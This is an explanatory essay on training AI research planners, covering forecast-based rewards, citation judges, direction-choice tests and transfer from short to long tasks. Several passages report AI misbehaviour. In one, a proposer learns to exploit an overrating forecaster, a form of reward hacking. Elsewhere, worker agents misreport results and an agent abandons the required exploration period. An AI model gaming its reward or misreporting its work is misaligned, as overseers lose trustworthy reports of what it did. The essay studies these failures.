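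A separate forecaster may be able to predict a plan's results about as well as the planner can. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models read a recent paper, proposed follow-up experiments and predicted whether each would reach a threshold they had set. A separate agent then attempted all the experiments. The same models predicted about as well when they saw only the paper and the written proposals, so the reading and searching they had done before proposing the experiments didn't measurably improve their forecasts.

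### Training on forecasts

The most direct test of forecasts as a reward is *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different optimizer. They estimate that testing every proposal in a typical training run of this kind would cost over $16 million. Instead, they used GPT-6 Sol's prediction of each proposal's gain as the reward, and gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. After each of three stages of training, they tested some of the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the results to the prompt. In total, they used 200 real experiments and spent about $56,000.

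They then ran proposals for new tasks to measure the real gains. For ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, the results were:

| Who proposes | Average gain | Best of four | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| The model trained on forecasts | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

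The best proposals improved along with the average, unlike in the experiment by Si and colleagues. One reason may be that the reward gave a bonus for less common kinds of change and ranked repeated proposals below all other workable ones.

The checks with real experiments were essential. When Lin and colleagues left the forecaster with its original 100 results, it initially picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but only 37% by the end of a longer training run, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to write proposals that the forecaster overrated. For example, the forecaster predicted that a certain optimizer change would help in one group of tasks, where it did harm. The share of proposals for these tasks that used the change rose from 30% to 79% with the fixed forecaster, but fell to 8% with the checks. With the checks, the forecaster was still right 61% of the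 time at the end.

The researchers also got a larger average gain when they ran the proposals with the highest forecasts than when they picked proposals at random (17.1 versus 10.8). Overrated proposals do the most damage because training would make them more common.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, explain mathematically why the checks are necessary. They write the predicted score as

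$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

where $r$ is the real score, $b$ is a systematic error and $\xi$ is random noise. Over many attempts the noise averages out, but the systematic error remains and limits how good the agent can get, however long it trains.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues trained agents to write complete solutions to Kaggle competitions, and used an untrained copy of each agent as its forecaster. In one version, they also ran about 10% of the groups for real and used these results to correct the forecasts. The scores are average percentiles on the leaderboards of competitions the agents hadn't trained on:

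| Source of reward | 4B agent | 9B agent | GPU-hours for the 9B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 | |
| Real results | 15.2 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Forecasts only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Forecasts with some real results | 16.4 | 21.6 | 349 |

Even uncorrected forecasts produced most of the improvement when used as rewards. Corrected forecasts worked better than real results and required less than a third of the compute.

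Forecasts don't have to be very accurate to be useful to a planner. In the earlier illustration of confounded feedback, running each of two plans once identified the better one 59% of the time. A forecaster that is right 61% of the time would be slightly more informative, and would take minutes instead of three months. But a forecaster's mistakes don't average out the way luck does. Three rounds of checks against real experiments, like those of Lin and colleagues, would take nine months if the experiments were three-month projects, which is slow but feasible provided the lab has enough finished projects to start with.

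### Citations as a substitute for results

Many research projects have no leaderboard score to predict. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations instead. From 2.1 million papers, the team made 720,341 pairs matched by field and publication time, in which one paper had far more citations. They used GRPO to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the accuracy of their 30-billion-parameter judge from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4. An answer again counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, its accuracy was 83.1%.

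Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins two of three gets 0.67. Three other language models chose the trained generator's ideas over the untrained one's 81.5% of the time.

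Most of this gain didn't depend on citations. A generator trained with an untrained judge won 73.0% of its comparisons, so learning from citations added only 8.5 percentage points. Other language models picked the winners and nobody ran the experiments, so the results are little evidence of whether the ideas work.

One objection is that citations measure attention more than quality. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* cites evidence that they reflect the visibility of authors and labs, the prestige of journals and conferences, and personal networks. Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher or covered very similar topics, and the judge also got better at predicting peer reviewers' scores. But it got better at predicting online attention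 too, and it explained one correct choice by the topic's general appeal, even though an experiment on a popular topic can be badly planned.

A more serious problem for planning is that an abstract usually states the results, which a plan can't do. Three earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, were ineffective at ranking 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gained citations when given only a paragraph about each paper's approach, without the results. Longer descriptions of the methods hardly helped. This suggests that some of the judge's accuracy may come from reading the results. It doesn't show that such forecasts are impossible, because the models had no special training for the task and 38 papers is a small sample.

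In the optimizer example, a reward based on citations could favor plan B, because a large false speedup would probably attract more attention than a small real one, at least until someone tuned the baseline.

### Choosing the direction that the authors chose

Another possible signal is what experienced researchers decided to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* tests whether models can predict such decisions, but doesn't train the models. Each of its 80 questions describes a project's goal and results so far, followed by two possible next steps. The project's authors recommended one step in their paper, and the other comes from a similar paper. The 19 source papers appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs.

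When shown the two options in both orders, eight models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of cases. Models often made the same non-standard choice, and most of these choices stayed the same when the question was reworded. In a small pilot, people who saw only one order chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

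These choices would make a poor reward. The authors' recommendation isn't necessarily the better direction, and nobody ran both to find out. Also, picking the option whose wording is closer to the project description would score 80%, better than any of the models, so a model trained on such questions could learn this rule without learning anything about research.

### What a forecaster of plans would need

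Choosing a direction and predicting which method will win are different from splitting a project into subtasks. None of these datasets records which subtasks a planner chose, what it told the workers or how it divided the budget. The closest case is the Kaggle solutions of Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, but one agent writes each entire solution without delegating any of it.

A forecaster of plans would also have to predict whether the lab's decision will be correct at full scale, not how large a speedup the plan will report. Training it requires past projects, including ones that went wrong, in which someone eventually found out whether the decision was correct.

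Systems like Faraday already produce some of the necessary records. A lab could give a forecaster only the plan and first briefs from two of Faraday's attempts at the same task, and ask which attempt got the higher final score. Since the task and the worker are the same, the forecaster couldn't succeed just by recognizing easy papers or strong coding agents. The final scores came from a judge, so experts would need to check some of them. If the forecaster did no better than chance, either the early decisions hardly affected the score or the forecaster couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones. Either way, its forecasts would be useless as a reward for planning.

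## Whether planning learned on short tasks carries over to long projects

All the planners described so far trained on tasks that take minutes or hours. A frontier research project can take months, involve many people and use far more compute. Training directly on such projects is impractical, since 700 updates on three-month projects, run one after another, would take 175 years. The case for outcome training therefore depends on whether a model can apply planning learned on short tasks to long ones.

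Transfer can mean that a planner copes with longer tasks, with other fields, or with goals that nobody has specified. A planner may manage one of these and not the others. For example, it could run a two-week replication well because the original paper defines the goal, yet make little progress in an afternoon on a vague question.

A task can also be long without being hard to plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long record may only mean that the agent made many mistakes.

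### Longer tasks

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of length by building tasks that had the same rules and needed the same kind of reasoning but took different numbers of actions to complete. Longer tasks made training severely unstable. The model had more chances to go wrong, so it found fewer successes to learn from, and it was harder to tell which actions had caused a failure.

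*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested two ways to shorten tasks: letting the model bundle several actions into one, and breaking the goal into subgoals. According to the paper's conference summary, both methods made training more stable on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained this way also did better on versions of the tasks longer than those they had practiced on. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a model that trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could then solve puzzles with 45.

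The arithmetic of compounding errors from Sinha and colleagues can explain this. These are the chances of finishing without a mistake:

| Accuracy per step | 25 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 10% |
| 99% | 78% | 64% |

Suppose practice on 25-step tasks raises a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99%. Its success rate on 45-step tasks then rises from 10% to 64%, although it has never seen one. But if one of the 45 steps is of an unfamiliar kind that the model gets right 5% of the time, its success rate is only 3%. The Sudoku models had this weakness. WisPaper notes that they coped with longer puzzles but had difficulty with puzzles that required a technique absent from their training.

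Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, tested gradual lengthening on something much closer to research. Their agent, with 106 billion parameters, has to read a machine learning paper and write code that reproduces its main results. They first trained it to imitate thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours per attempt, later four and finally six. The reward came from a judge that graded the code against a rubric. On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, the scores after each stage were:

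| Training so far | Score |
|---|---|
| General imitation only | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long replication attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitating long attempts added 17.3 points and reinforcement learning added 6.7. The imitation stage also lengthened the agent's average attempt from 1.5 hours to 8.9, so even the six-hour limit would have cut off a typical attempt. The agent therefore improved at full replications while practicing on incomplete ones, which is some evidence of transfer to longer tasks.

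More than half of the gain from reinforcement learning came in the six-hour stage. The agent may have needed longer attempts to learn certain things, or it may just have benefited from more training. A run with a six-hour limit from the start would help distinguish these explanations. Reinforcement learning had little effect on other kinds of work. The final agent solved 314 of 500 software problems, compared with 304 for the version trained only by imitation, and 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, compared with 7. Both differences could be due to chance.

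Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Elastic Horizon* that gradually raising the limit on an agent's interactions worked better than a fixed limit, but that the gains leveled off at a length that depended on the task. Their system sets the limit based on how many turns successful attempts take. If nine out of ten successful attempts finish within 30 turns, allowing 75 mostly prolongs the failing ones.

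The training horizon also affects when an agent stops. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained with short horizons stopped too early, while those trained with very long ones kept acting after there was nothing useful left to do. Training on all the short examples and then on a selected half of the long ones produced more reliable agents than training on all the long ones. A planner may therefore need only a modest number of long projects if they are well chosen, though this still requires a pool of long projects to select from.

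Some forecasts assume that the longer a task's horizon, the more training a model needs to learn it without practice on shorter tasks. The forum post *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* calls the empirical evidence for this inconclusive. It also argues that the assumption would give poor estimates even if it were true, because practice on easier or related tasks greatly reduces the training needed.

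### Other fields

Faraday trained on machine learning papers and did better than its rivals on papers from other sciences, and the medical planner of Goel and colleagues improved on machine learning goals. Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence make a larger claim about transfer in *AREX-2*. They propose that improving a solution over many rounds is a general skill, because an agent has to see what is wrong, decide what to change, and keep going after a setback whether it is working on a program or a research report. If they are right, a lab can teach the skill wherever feedback is easy to get.

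The researchers built training tasks from machine learning code and programming contests, where a score shows right away whether a change helped. A teacher agent worked on each task for hours, and the researchers kept the attempts that ended with a high score, including the failed experiments and abandoned approaches within them. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate only the decisions that had led to progress. The failures stayed in its context so that it could learn how to respond to them.

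Qian and colleagues describe training only by imitation, with outcomes used only to select which attempts to imitate. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that a pass/fail policy-gradient update amounts to imitating the model's own successful attempts, so imitation and reinforcement learning are related. But AREX-2 was trained to imitate a more capable teacher, and a lab that wants its best model to plan better than any existing one has no such teacher.

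The researchers added no new examples of web research, yet the model beat its predecessor, a system more than four times as large, on four tests of research and reasoning:

| Benchmark | AREX (122B) | AREX-2 (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| GAIA | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| DeepSearchQA | 89.9 | 93.8 |

Qian and colleagues attribute the gains to transfer, because both systems learned from the same web research data. But they also switched from the Qwen3.5 family in *AREX* to Qwen3.8 in AREX-2, and the newer base model may be better at these tasks. Separating the two causes would require training Qwen3.8 on the old research data alone.

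AREX-2's accuracy on BrowseComp also rose with additional time, from 64.8% with an average of 47 turns to 84.0% with 143, even though it received no feedback on whether its current answer was right. This is encouraging for research planning, where a flawed result is rarely flagged as wrong. Still, the agent was refining a single answer, which is closer to replanning than to dividing a project among workers.

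Written advice can provide some of the benefit of training. On a set of Kaggle competitions, the untrained base model won medals in 28.8% of cases, and in 68.2% when given more rounds and advice about machine learning and the particular task. Training raised this to 81.8%. A lab could give a planner notes on how an unfamiliar field works, so less would have to carry over from training.

### Goals that nobody has specified

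The planner of a new project may start with only a question and have to decide what would count as an answer, whereas a replication provides a paper to follow and a Kaggle competition provides a score to raise.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for GPUs. It could launch workers, check how much time and money it had left, and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a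 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did the engineering without help, repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Workers misreported results five times, and the planner noticed every time. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. Most of the problems were in the planning that came after those hypotheses.

The agent working on personas set aside 42 hours to explore several methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the others. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It never changed direction again, though it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. The instructions had required 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a second agent judged that the exploration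 had been sufficient.

Both agents also spent less than half their budget for model calls. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate properly.

Rejecting ideas after small tests is especially harmful when the agent never returns to them. Suppose one of six approaches works, and a quick test detects a working approach 30% of the time. An agent that drops every approach after one failed test would discard the good one in 70% of projects. A larger test that detects it 80% of the time would reduce that to 20%, and an agent with 110 hours left has time to run it.

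Across fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the flaws that the human experts later pointed out. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They rarely used their option to have a new worker start from scratch on a different approach.

Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them toward negative results. But other recent tests with more precise targets had similar outcomes. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU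 time. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, November 2026) tested five models on 25 machine learning research challenges in which agents design their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target with 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs. Tests of older models on the ResearchGym benchmark in February 2026 also found poor time management and trouble coordinating parallel experiments.

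Some evidence also comes from Google DeepMind, which said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Many of those changes have little to do with research planning. In November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. These statements are compatible, because AI can speed up research a lot by carrying out work that people have planned.

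### Are long projects made of familiar decisions?

Most decisions in a long project may also occur in short ones. In week ten, a planner reads the latest results, decides which experiment to run next and writes a brief for a worker, much as it would in the second hour of a small project. If someone keeps a good summary of the earlier work, the two decisions may look almost the same.

Delegation makes this argument stronger. Faraday took about 50 turns in an attempt of up to an hour. If the planner delegated a two-day task on each turn, 50 turns would cover more than three months without requiring more decisions. This is the same as bundling actions in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It removes much of the difficulty of having many steps, although the planner still has to wait three months for the outcome.

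Sudoku has obvious subgoals, such as completing one of the 3×3 boxes, but in research, finding good subgoals is a large part of the skill the planner is supposed to learn. The same limitation applies to *h1*, which creates long training problems by chaining short ones, rewards only the final answer, and makes the chains harder as the model improves. A model trained this way can learn to carry out many dependent steps, but whoever builds the chain chooses the steps.

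Some decisions, such as how far to trust a small experiment as a guide to a large one, don't come up in short tasks. In the optimizer example, the best speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4x on small models to 1.1x on larger ones. Suppose switching is worthwhile only if the speedup is at least 1.2x. A planner trained on one-hour tasks, with its decisions graded on the small model, will learn to switch. It will also learn to skip the comparison at three sizes, because the extra sizes take time and add no reward. Both habits would be wrong on the large run, because the speedup there is too small to justify switching and the comparison would have helped the planner see that.

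A lab could teach this decision with a short task that rewards planning for a larger scale. The planner could run only small models, but the lab would grade its recommendation against a large run that somebody has already done. The planner would then earn more reward by checking how the speedup changes with model size. Large runs are expensive, so few are available for this, and a planner might memorize the famous ones.

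Deciding when to abandon a line of work after several weeks is harder to turn into an exercise. In a one-hour task, dropping an idea too soon wastes only a few minutes of work, and the planner may only have time for a quick test. The agents that rejected six approaches in 14 hours may have been following a habit that works well in short tasks, though nobody has tested this explanation. A lab could start the planner in the middle of a recorded project and ask it whether to continue. But the record shows whether the idea worked only if the original researchers continued, so the planner can't learn from these records which good ideas people abandoned too early.

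### Could training fix these failures?

Poor results on open-ended research measure what current models can do, and a model can be bad at something it would learn quickly. Faraday, for example, ranked last before its training and first on most tasks afterward. So the two rejected papers don't rule out that a model could learn to plan such projects if a lab rewarded it for doing so.

Opus 4.8's results are evidence against the idea that good planning comes automatically with skill at other long tasks. The model could work for days and solve difficult engineering problems, but in the same projects it explored too little and stuck with weak approaches. Anthropic doesn't publish all the tasks it trains on, so outsiders don't know how much practice the model had had with open-ended projects. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

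Poor use of time and money looks like one of the easier failures to train away. A lab could give an agent the same task with limits of one, four and sixteen hours, and reward only the quality of the result. A planner that always stopped after an hour would then score lower than one that used the extra time well. Rewarding the agent for using its whole budget would teach it to run pointless experiments.

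Judging whether a line of research is good enough is harder, because someone has to grade it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI reviewers might be able to, since they correctly rejected the agents' drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Such a reviewer would be useless for training, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical grades. The reviewers therefore also need to be tested on good papers and on pairs of drafts where one is only slightly better than the other.

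The most direct test of transfer would be to train a planner on tasks of up to an hour, then compare it with its untrained version on tasks of one hour, eight hours and several days, using the same workers for both. If the trained planner's lead stayed about the same, training on short tasks would be enough, at least for projects of up to several days. If the lead disappeared on the longest tasks, the planner would have learned something specific to short ones. Faraday's eight-hour tests were a small step toward this, although the goal of each test came from a paper.
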